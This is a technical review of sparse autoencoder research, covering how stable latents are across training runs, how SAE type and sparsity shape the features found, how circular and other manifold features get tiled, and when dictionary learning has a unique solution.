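Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stability visible in a single run. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had a match in neither.

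The best single predictor of a latent's stability was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time. Firing frequency gave the right order 61% of the time, and six measures combined did so 87% of the time.

Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents were more stable across runs, the opposite of what they had expected. They had thought that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while latents in a crowded region could be arranged in many ways, as in the plane in the synthetic example. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that attract latents in every run, while isolated latents may arise by chance from the starting weights.

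The subspace account offers a different explanation, that latents match because every run fills the same region with them. A latent in that region would then usually have a neighbour with a similarity above 0.7 in another run, even if the two represented different things. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing activations. Stable latents fired on the same tokens as their matches, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions. The correlation with the next most similar latent in the other SAE was at most 0.03. This is good evidence that matched latents represent the same thing.

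It is weaker evidence against the subspace account itself, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses shared subspaces to explain latents that don't recur across runs, and these have no match whose activations could be compared. Both papers could be right if stable latents are real matches in crowded regions and unstable ones are different ways of dividing up what is left. But crowding is hard to reconcile with the plane example, where the unstable latents were the ones that shared a small space.

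Lim and colleagues also trained a predictor on Pythia-70M and applied it to larger Pythia models, where it did almost as well as predictors trained on those models. It did fairly well on GPT-2, but only after they rescaled the measures to suit that model. An analyst might therefore be able to estimate stability from one run, at least for TopK SAEs. Stability became harder to predict as more latents were allowed to be active. At 256 active latents per token, 69% of the dictionary was dead and only 16% of the rest was stable.

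### What the cosine threshold decides

Most of these figures depend on a similarity cut-off of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. At that angle, only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, such a match is far closer than chance would produce, but the two features can still differ substantially.

In a small subspace, the same threshold can be too lenient. Suppose one run finds four latents in a plane, pointing north, east, south and west, and a second run finds four pointing northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. Each latent is 45 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.707. Every latent therefore has a match at a threshold of 0.7, but none does at 0.75.

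Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that a threshold can also be too strict. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired latents by encoder and by decoder, as Paulo and Belrose did, and reported how often the two pairings agreed on a partner and how often the pair also passed the 0.7 threshold. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B.

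| SAE type | Training tokens | Pairings agree on a partner | Also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Two thirds of the latents in the smallest BatchTopK run had an agreed partner, but hardly any were close enough to that partner to count as shared. The average similarity between paired decoder directions was 0.45, roughly what *Position* would have reported for the same SAEs.

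Lowering the threshold would count more pairs but also let in false ones. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the smaller run fired on words about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs in the paper also occupy the same position in both dictionaries, such as latent 1507 in each, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, part of the agreement comes from the shared start, and SAEs trained from different seeds would probably agree less.

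SAEs needed much less text to reconstruct activations well than to learn reproducible latents. Those trained on 25 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. An analyst who stops training when reconstruction stops improving will therefore have an SAE that reconstructs activations about as well as one from a longer run, but many of its latents will differ from the longer run's. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grows, SAEs trained on less text should end up with the same latents as the full run, but only if a single best dictionary exists and training finds it.

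The choice of threshold matters less for comparisons within a study. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that raising the threshold lowered the stable share for every type of SAE but did not change how the types ranked, with ReLU the most stable. It is therefore safer to claim that one type is more stable than another than to claim that an SAE has found a given percentage of a model's features.

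### Getting runs to agree

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights during training. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents common to three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. It also caused about 90% of the latents to collapse to zero. With 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained usable.

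The researchers suspect that the penalty mostly works by choosing a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might do as well, but they did not train one to check. They also tested whether adding a latent's direction to the model's activations pushed its writing towards the expected concept. The success rate rose from 6% to 13% with the penalty. These rates count only latents for which a language model could produce a valid description, which excluded 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE.

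Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder direction that matched one from another seed above 0.7. Lim and colleagues studied the same layer of the same model and found that 64% of latents had a match in both of the other seeds. Their dictionary was half the size, and they trained it on a billion tokens. Training length may explain much of the gap. Among the latents they could label as clearly stable or clearly unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

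Another method leaves training unchanged and combines several runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled the latents from several SAEs and treated any two with a similarity of 0.7 or more as duplicates. It kept the 16,384 latents that recurred most often, built a new SAE from them, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. On a standard set of benchmarks, it did slightly better at detecting concepts with a single latent and slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information.

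An SAE built from the latents that recurred least often across runs did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. But during the brief training of the better SAE, some of its latents moved towards directions that recurred less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. A drawback of pooling is that the analyst has to train several SAEs to get one.

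Other methods train several SAEs side by side and reward them for having similar latents. *Position* argues that this treats the symptom rather than the cause. Training them this way also makes agreement less informative, because a match between two SAEs that were trained to agree isn't independent confirmation of either one's features.

### Whether a stable latent is a feature

A latent can reflect something in the model without being stable across runs. The features in the plane show this, and so does another synthetic experiment in *Position*, where the data contained 80 features and the SAE had 160 latents. The trained dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could represent the same feature almost equally well, and each run ended up with a different selection. When the SAE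 had 80 latents for 800 features, the similarities were 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between dictionaries. An analyst therefore can't tell from low agreement whether a dictionary is too large or too small.

In *Position*'s synthetic data, rare features received too few latents to be learned reliably, although they were as real as the common ones. An analyst who keeps only the latents that recur across runs will therefore tend to discard rare features.

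A latent can also be stable without reflecting a feature. Principal component analysis has no random seed, so it returns the same directions for the same data, yet hardly anyone would call these the model's features for that reason. An SAE's training objective can likewise produce errors that recur across runs. In the earlier example of mathematical prose, the dictionary with the lowest loss had no latent for any single property the model was built with, and runs with any seed should tend towards that dictionary. Absorption and mixing caused by a low L0 also come from the objective, which is the same in every run.

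As well as sharing an objective, the SAEs within each study (Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues, and the 96 runs on GPT-2) were trained on the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this makes latents easier to match, but none of these studies tested what happens when the order changes. Latents from different runs may also fire on the same tokens without the model using them in the same way, and checking that would require intervening on the model. Finally, all 96 GPT-2 SAEs in the main experiment were TopK SAEs, so any distortion caused by that type would have appeared in all of them.

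## Does the type of autoencoder decide what is found?

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs differ mainly in the rule that decides which latents fire. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that this rule determines which concepts an SAE can find, because each rule suits concepts arranged in a particular way in activation space.

### Planes and angles

Their argument starts from a latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors on which it fires. A ReLU latent fires when wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ is above zero, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). A JumpReLU latent has a higher threshold, but its boundary is also flat.

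In a TopK SAE, a latent fires only if its score is among the k highest, so its receptive field also depends on the other latents. If the constants cᵢ are zero, doubling the length of a centred vector doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. Which latents fire then depends only on the vector's direction, and each receptive field is a group of wedges that meet at a point.

To represent one concept cleanly, a latent must fire on inputs with that concept and on no others. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can do this only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else, and a TopK latent can do it only if direction alone separates the concept. TopK SAEs also use the same number of latents for every input, which works best if every concept takes the same number of directions to describe.

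Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A flat boundary can separate the nearest or the farthest from the other two, but it can't isolate the middle one. A boundary based on angle can't separate any of them. A latent that fired only near a chosen reference point could isolate any one of them, but these types of SAE have no such latents.

### Concepts that break the assumptions

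Hindupur and colleagues built a new type of SAE, SpaDE, in which each latent has a reference point. A latent fires more strongly the closer the input is to its reference point, and latents with distant points stay at zero. The strengths always add up to 1, but the number of active latents can vary between inputs. They compared SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on data that violated the older types' assumptions.

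In one experiment, each concept was a cluster of points in two dimensions. A straight line could separate a cluster from the rest if it was far from the origin, but not if it was closer in. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never scored above 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK latents did about equally well on both clusters, but not very well on either. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both, although SpaDE also seemed to split one of the clusters in two.

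Another experiment tested the effect of dimension, using five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. A TopK SAE explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. With a k of 8, it would therefore describe only the smallest cluster well. The other types of SAE used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and explained at least 80% of the variance in nearly all clusters over a range of settings.

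Similar differences appeared in trained networks. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE latents identified parts of speech better than ReLU and JumpReLU latents did, and the best sparsity level differed between parts of speech. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE latents best matched individual image classes, with perfect scores for a few, such as French horns and petrol pumps.

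Hindupur and colleagues conclude that switching from one type of SAE to another can reveal some concepts and hide others. They recommend choosing a type that fits the geometry of the concepts. This advice is hard to follow because analysts usually train SAEs to find out what concepts a model has, so they don't yet know their geometry.

The experiments also favour SpaDE because each input had only one of the concepts of interest, whereas a language model's activations are thought to combine many features at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that latents with reference points can't separate features that add together in this way. If each activation is the sum of a weekday and a city, for example, every reference point has to stand for a combination such as Monday in Paris. Seven weekdays and 100 cities would then need 700 latents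 instead of 107. When Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it explained only about 62% of the variance, while most of the other types they trained explained around 85% or more.

### Features with more than one dimension

The older SAE types also assume that a feature is a single direction with a strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues tested this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Its best-known example is a circle on which a model places the days of the week in order.

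Any set of points in a plane has two coordinates, so the researchers needed a test for whether two dimensions form one feature or two. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates divide into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and two breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. A feature that can't be divided in either way is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and nearly every point has both coordinates active.

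Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers also use two indices to measure how close a feature is to being reducible. The first is the smallest amount of information, over all rotations, that one part of the feature gives about the other. The second is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around a single line. An irreducible feature scores high on the first index and low on the second.

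They looked for such features by grouping the latents of existing SAEs with similar decoder directions, then reconstructing the activations from one group at a time and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 Small, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century formed circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score.

To find out whether models use the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the activation's position on the circle to a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so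 finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

### Spanning and tiling a circle

An SAE can represent a circle by spanning it, using a small, fixed group of latents as axes for the plane that contains it, or by tiling it, using many latents that each fire on a short arc. Engels and colleagues expected tiling, because spanning needs at least two active latents on most inputs and the sparsity penalty discourages activating more latents.

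To see what happens as the dictionary grows, suppose the data are points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE spaces its latents evenly around it. If only the nearest latent may fire, a point at an angle θ from it has a squared error of sin²θ. If two latents may fire, those on either side of the point can reconstruct it exactly, and the loss then depends only on the sum of their activations.

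| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Average squared error, one active latent | Average sum of strengths, two active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.013 | 1.01 |

The spanning solution has four latents, two of them active, because strengths can't be negative and each of the two axes needs a latent for each direction. Each doubling of the number of latents then cuts the error to about a quarter, or brings the sum of strengths closer to 1. Neither number reaches its limit, so adding a latent always lowers the loss slightly. An analyst comparing these dictionaries would see four latents split into eight and then into 16, each clearly representing a particular arc. But the circle hasn't changed, and it still takes only two coordinates to describe. The positions of the arcs are also arbitrary, since rotating all 16 latents by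 five degrees would give an equally good dictionary.

Splitting can stop if the points are not spread evenly. When Engels and colleagues plotted the weekdays, the points mostly sat in seven clusters. Seven latents, one per cluster, would reconstruct such data almost perfectly with only one active at a time, and adding more would improve almost nothing. But in Mistral 7B, a phrase such as "very early on Monday" fell between Sunday and Monday on the circle. The more such phrases the text contains, the more a larger dictionary gains by splitting the arcs again.

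### What trained SAEs do

Bhalla and colleagues studied spanning and tiling for feature manifolds in general, which are curves or surfaces in activation space along which a quantity such as temperature or colour varies smoothly. They call spanning "capture" and distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch and the patches barely overlap. In dilution, many overlapping latents fire on each part of the manifold, and no small group is enough to reconstruct all of it.

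TopK SAEs trained on artificial data that combined circles, spheres, Möbius strips and other shapes came closest to spanning the shapes when about four latents could be active at once. The representation of the shapes shattered with fewer active latents and became diluted with more. A single type of SAE can therefore represent the same object in different ways, depending on the sparsity level the analyst chooses.

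Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B inputs that varied only one quantity, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They trained five types of SAE (ReLU with the usual penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and tested how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold, adding the most useful remaining latent at each step. Averaged over the five types, the explained variance levelled off only after they had added far more latents than the manifold had dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs don't span manifolds compactly and mostly dilute them. Because they report an average, the result doesn't show whether some types come closer to spanning than others.

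The types of autoencoder divided the space differently. Around the weekdays, TopK latents covered wedges, while latents trained with the usual sparsity penalty had straight boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues would predict. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Someone reading either kind of latent alone would not guess that the model arranges years along a curve.

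Dilution also makes it harder to find which latents belong together. Grouping them by decoder direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail because latents that span a plane may be at right angles to each other. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, a method from physics for estimating which units directly influence each other. Latents that span a manifold tend to fire together, while latents that shatter it tend to exclude each other, and both patterns produce strong links in the Ising model.

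They compared five ways of measuring these links on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. The Ising links and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the three groups best, while decoder similarity failed. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered several known manifolds and found a new one for uncertainty about scientific measurements. The researchers still call this kind of analysis a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

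### Can manifolds use up the dictionary?

If each extra latent on a circle lowers the loss, an SAE might keep adding latents to common manifolds instead of learning rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of dividing latents among features. Each feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and has a loss Lᵢ that depends on how many latents, nᵢ, it gets. The SAE chooses the division that minimizes the total:

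p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, each needs only one latent, and an SAE with N latents learns the N most common features. If features are manifolds, the number learned depends on two rates. The frequency of the feature at rank i falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so a shrinking fraction of the latents goes to new features. With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.05, a dictionary 100 times larger would learn only about 25 times as many features.

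A single manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was a manifold. When β was much smaller than α, the SAE learned just 3 million features, because nearly all of the latents went to the manifold. Counting latents would then overestimate the number of features in the model by a factor of more than 30.

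Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. On artificial hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, SAE loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05. But when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, which matches the spanning solution. Features that can be weak or strong vary in this way, as do the weekday representations in GPT-2, so this may be the more realistic case.

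The flat boundaries of ReLU and JumpReLU latents may explain the difference. Suppose a latent fires on points within 22.5° of its direction on a circle of radius 1. On a circle of radius 2, it fires on points within about 62°, and on a circle of radius 0.9 it never fires. No threshold gives it a narrow arc at every radius, so tiling stops working when the radius varies. Michaud and colleagues tested only these two types on artificial manifolds. TopK latents are selected by angle, which doesn't change with radius, so a TopK SAE might still tile where the other two types can't.

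Estimating α for a language model is also difficult. Michaud and colleagues use the firing frequencies of latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs to suggest a value between 0.5 and 0.7, which would be the harmful case if β is 0.05. However, frequencies in those SAEs fell with rank at exponents of only −0.57 and −0.74. The exponent is −(1+α) in the paper's formula, so α would be negative, which would be the harmless case. Absorption and tiling also change how often latents fire, so latent frequencies are a poor guide to how common the features are.

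If latents densely tiled a manifold, neighboring latents would have nearly identical directions. Michaud and colleagues found few pairs of latents that similar in the Gemma Scope SAEs. In the one SAE whose pairs they examined closely, one latent of each pair was dead. This is some evidence that language model SAEs don't use thousands of latents to tile one small manifold, although it is compatible with the looser overlap that Bhalla and colleagues found.

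### Tying latents to the data

When many tilings are equally good, an analyst can get a repeatable one by restricting where the latents may point. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with no negative weights. Every direction therefore lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the points. To make this practical, the method replaces the full data with the centres of clusters found by k-means. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, allows each direction to move a limited distance outside the hull.

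Archetypal SAEs were developed for image models. Four ordinary TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.5 between matched latents. The archetypal versions scored much higher, and the relaxed version, RA-SAE, reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs.

The constraint assumes that a feature resembles an activation or a blend of several. This may not be true if features always occur in combination. In the earlier example of mathematical prose, the activations were p + c₁, p + c₂ and p + c₃, where p was the general property. No weighted average of these vectors points along p alone or c₁ alone, so an archetypal dictionary can't contain either direction. An ordinary SAE could have represented both, though it didn't learn them in that example. RA-SAE could come closer to them than a strictly archetypal dictionary, depending on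 how far the analyst lets its directions move.

The gain in stability may not come from this constraint. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung point out that the archetypal SAEs in the original comparison all started from the same k-means centres, so their decoder directions were identical before training, while the ordinary SAEs started from different random weights. They repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-160M, with the archetypal SAEs also starting from random weights. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between two runs (one minus the cosine similarity to the nearest latent) was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. With the shared starting point, the distance stayed at zero throughout.

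They also found that cosine similarity can be misleadingly high for latents tied to the data. Activation vectors often lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, so any two blends of them point in similar directions. The k-means centres for Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 to each other, which fell to 0.002 once the researchers subtracted the mean activation. For DINOv2, it fell from 0.30 to about zero. The published code for the archetypal SAEs doesn't subtract the mean, so some of their reported stability could come from this shared offset.

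Brzozowski and Chung argue that agreement between runs is evidence only if the runs started from different points and moved towards the same solution. They leave open whether the archetypal constraint has other advantages.

### Does the choice disappear?

Treating a whole circle as the feature removes one choice, since it no longer matters whether an SAE covers it with eight latents or 16. Bhalla and colleagues also found that different types of SAE agree better on manifolds than on latents. The types matched only weakly in their decoder directions and in their activations on random text, but their activations agreed strongly when the comparison used only inputs from one manifold.

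SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same manifold shapes because, as Bhalla and colleagues note, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. Principal component analysis of the raw activations showed the same shapes without an SAE. The agreement between SAEs is good evidence that the activations have these shapes, whatever type of SAE is used. It is little evidence about which shapes count as separate features, because Bhalla and colleagues had already chosen the quantity for each manifold and written inputs that varied it.

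An analyst still has to decide what counts as one manifold. Llama 3.1 8B arranges colours on a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness along it. This could be one two-dimensional feature or two features that combine. Engels and colleagues proposed a test that can distinguish these cases, but its result depends on the text. In a collection of colour codes where hue and lightness vary independently, the test would separate them, provided they lie along different directions. In descriptions of paintings, where yellows might usually be light and blues dark, the test could treat hue and lightness as one feature.

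Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their test is purely statistical and that its two indices give a possibly subjective degree of reducibility, with no natural cut-off. The order of the candidates also depends on how the analyst combines the indices. When the researchers combined them a second way, the weekday and year groups stayed near the top, but the month group fell from 28th to 105th.

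## When does mathematics guarantee a unique set of features?

Changing the size, seed or type of an SAE changes its latents, but the activations might still determine a single list of features that a better method would find. SAEs are one approach to dictionary learning, the problem of recovering a hidden list of directions from data points that each combine a few of them. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which this problem has only one answer.

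Suppose that every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of m fixed directions, with no bias and at most k nonzero weights. The list of directions is called a dictionary, and the weights for each vector are called a k-sparse code. The analyst sees many vectors and has to find both the directions and the weights. The data cannot determine the order or scale of the directions, because renumbering them, or doubling one and halving its weights, leaves every vector the same. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine everything about it except order and scale.

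### Lines, planes and corners

In the simplest case, the activations lie in a plane and each uses only one feature direction. If there are three directions, all the points fall on three lines through the origin, and the analyst can read the directions off a plot, even though there are more directions than dimensions.

Now suppose there are two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every point uses both. The points spread out over the plane, and any two independent directions can reproduce them all. For example, (3, 4) is 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but it is also 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 1). SAEs don't allow negative strengths, which rules out some pairs, but any pair with all the points in the wedge between its two directions still fits.

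The directions can sometimes be determined uniquely even when each point uses two of them. For example, if three directions in three-dimensional space are at right angles and each point uses two of them, the points lie on three planes, like the floor and two walls that meet in the corner of a room. Each pair of planes intersects in a line, and these three lines are the directions.

The analyst can recover all three directions only if all three pairs occur. If the second and third directions never occur together, there are only two planes. Their intersection gives the first direction, but the second could be any other direction in its plane. Hierarchies cause the same problem. If the strengths in the earlier example of mathematical prose varied freely, the planes for algebra, geometry and statistics would intersect along the general property p, so the analyst could recover p. But c₁ and p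 + c₁ would fit the data equally well as the direction for algebra.

### The spark condition

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero with at least one nonzero weight. Three directions in a plane have a spark of 3 if no two lie on the same line.

If the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has more than one k-sparse code. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reviews this standard result in connection with SAEs. If a vector had two different k-sparse codes, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero, so the spark would be 2k or less.

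In the plane, a spark of 3 is enough when each point uses one direction, but two directions per point would require a spark of at least 5. In a space of n dimensions, any n + 1 directions are dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1 and k can be at most n/2. For the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small, the limit is 384 active directions, far more than the 35 to 44 in the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained.

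A few badly placed directions can still lower the spark of a whole dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The second and third point in opposite directions, like the pairs in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, so the spark is 2. With strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and an SAE that has all the right directions returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No method could tell from this activation alone which strengths were the real ones, because both sets produce it.

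### Hillar and Sommer's theorem

The spark condition guarantees unique strengths when the directions are known. Finding unknown directions is a harder problem. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that it has a unique answer under these conditions:

- Every data point is exactly a sum of at most k directions from a list of m.
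- The spark of the list is greater than 2k.
- The data include enough points for every possible combination of k directions, with strengths that vary from point to point.
- Any competing dictionary also has m directions and uses at most k of them for each point.

A competing dictionary that reproduces all the data must then match the original, apart from order and scale, and its codes must match too. An earlier theorem assumed that the competing dictionary also satisfies the spark condition, but Hillar and Sommer showed that this assumption is unnecessary.

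The proof generalises the example of the corner of a room. Points that use the same k directions lie in the same flat region. If there are enough of these points, the competing dictionary must also have k directions that span that region. Intersecting such regions gives smaller ones spanned by k − 1 directions, and repeating this step eventually leaves single lines.

If the strengths are random, k + 1 points for each combination of k directions are enough. For three directions used in pairs, this comes to nine points. For 1,000 directions used ten at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, so it comes to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ points. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion points. Hillar and Sommer mention computer experiments in which much less data was enough. They leave open how far their numbers could be reduced, whether training will find the unique dictionary, and what happens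 when the data contain noise.

Their paper also describes a correct dictionary that looks meaningless. Researchers had compressed patches of natural images with a random matrix and trained dictionaries on the compressed patches. The learned directions looked like noise, while those learned from the uncompressed patches look like small edges, but the codes matched. Hillar and Sommer conclude that visible structure in a dictionary should not be the only test of whether learning has worked.

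### A recovery proof for SAEs

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a uniqueness result designed for SAEs. It doesn't require the analyst to know the number of features, or every combination of features to occur. Instead it has four other conditions:

- Each activation contains at most a small, fixed number of features, however many features there are in total.
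- When a feature is present, its average strength is not close to zero.
- No two features occur together often. For any pair, the fraction of one feature's occurrences on which the other is also present must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
- The directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

Their definition of identifiability also allows for splitting. A competing dictionary may have more directions than the original, as long as they fall into separate groups and a positive combination of the directions in each group gives one original feature. The original is then the smallest dictionary that fits. This covers a latent that splits cleanly, but not the pattern Bricken and colleagues saw, in which latents also merged. Because the theorem compares only dictionaries that meet all four conditions, it doesn't exclude a competitor whose directions overlap, as the latents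 for algebra, geometry and statistics did.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a training method called bias adaptation recovers the features. The method adjusts the constant in each latent's encoder until the latent fires at a chosen rate, and it uses no sparsity penalty. The proof covers a simplified version, in which the constants stay fixed and training changes only the weights. It assumes that the feature directions are random and that all features are about equally common. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery collapsed as the rate of co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%, as the theory predicts.

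They then applied a fuller version of the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared latents across random seeds. The method's latents were more consistent than those of TopK SAEs. However, even though a simplified version of the method has a recovery proof, SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty were more consistent in three of four comparisons. Each of the four covered only a small, top-ranked fraction of the latents.

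### How SAEs fail on ideal data

If an SAE can't recover known directions from artificial data that fit the assumptions, the problem is with the SAE or its training. Standard SAEs often fail this way, for several reasons.

Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error recovers the features if they are so rare that two almost never occur together and the angle between any two of their directions is at least 90°. The solution is unique if there are as many latents as features. This is essentially the case of points on lines. When features occur together, the best SAE can get their strengths wrong, as in the example with opposite directions.

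*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that if there are more latents than features, many different SAEs can have zero error, including some that recover none of the features. The analysis approximates the loss by treating each feature as if it occurred alone, and leaves out the sparsity penalty.

Training can also get stuck. Suppose there are two features at right angles, and one of two latents fires for both while the other is dead. Tang and colleagues show that no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone then reduces the error. They also built a benchmark with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each absent 99% of the time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on it. TopK SAEs recovered 85% of the features, where recovery means a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the nearest latent's encoder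 direction. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. The average best similarity for ReLU was only 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. ReLU SAEs were the most stable type on GPT-2, so their low score here may reflect how those runs were set up rather than a general weakness.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) built data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time, and trained SAEs of exactly the right size. They name three properties of SAEs that hinder identifiability. First, classical dictionary learning allows negative strengths, as their data did, but an ordinary SAE needs two latents to represent a direction and its opposite. Second, the directions that an SAE learns may overlap too much for each input to have only one sparse code. Third, an SAE's encoder computes the code in a single pass,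 which may be too simple to find the right one. The table shows how similar the dictionaries were across seeds for each version of the SAE, on the synthetic data and on activations from Pythia-160M.

| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.813 |
| TopK with negative strengths allowed | 0.935 | 0.873 |
| Also with a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.933 | 0.858 |
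| Also with a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.797 |

The combined changes solved the problem almost completely on synthetic data. On Pythia-160M, the SAE with the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but was the least stable of the four. Nelson and colleagues attribute its instability to the difficulty of training it. Another possible explanation is that real activations are not sums of a few directions from a fixed list of 4,096, so better reconstruction doesn't lead every run to the same features.

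Their paper also proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders sharing the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents on the same input. In the synthetic data, once negative strengths were allowed, two SAEs had nearly the same directions, but only about half of the latents active in either SAE on a given input were active in both. When the researchers replaced the encoders with a slower standard algorithm for finding sparse codes, the overlap rose to 91%.

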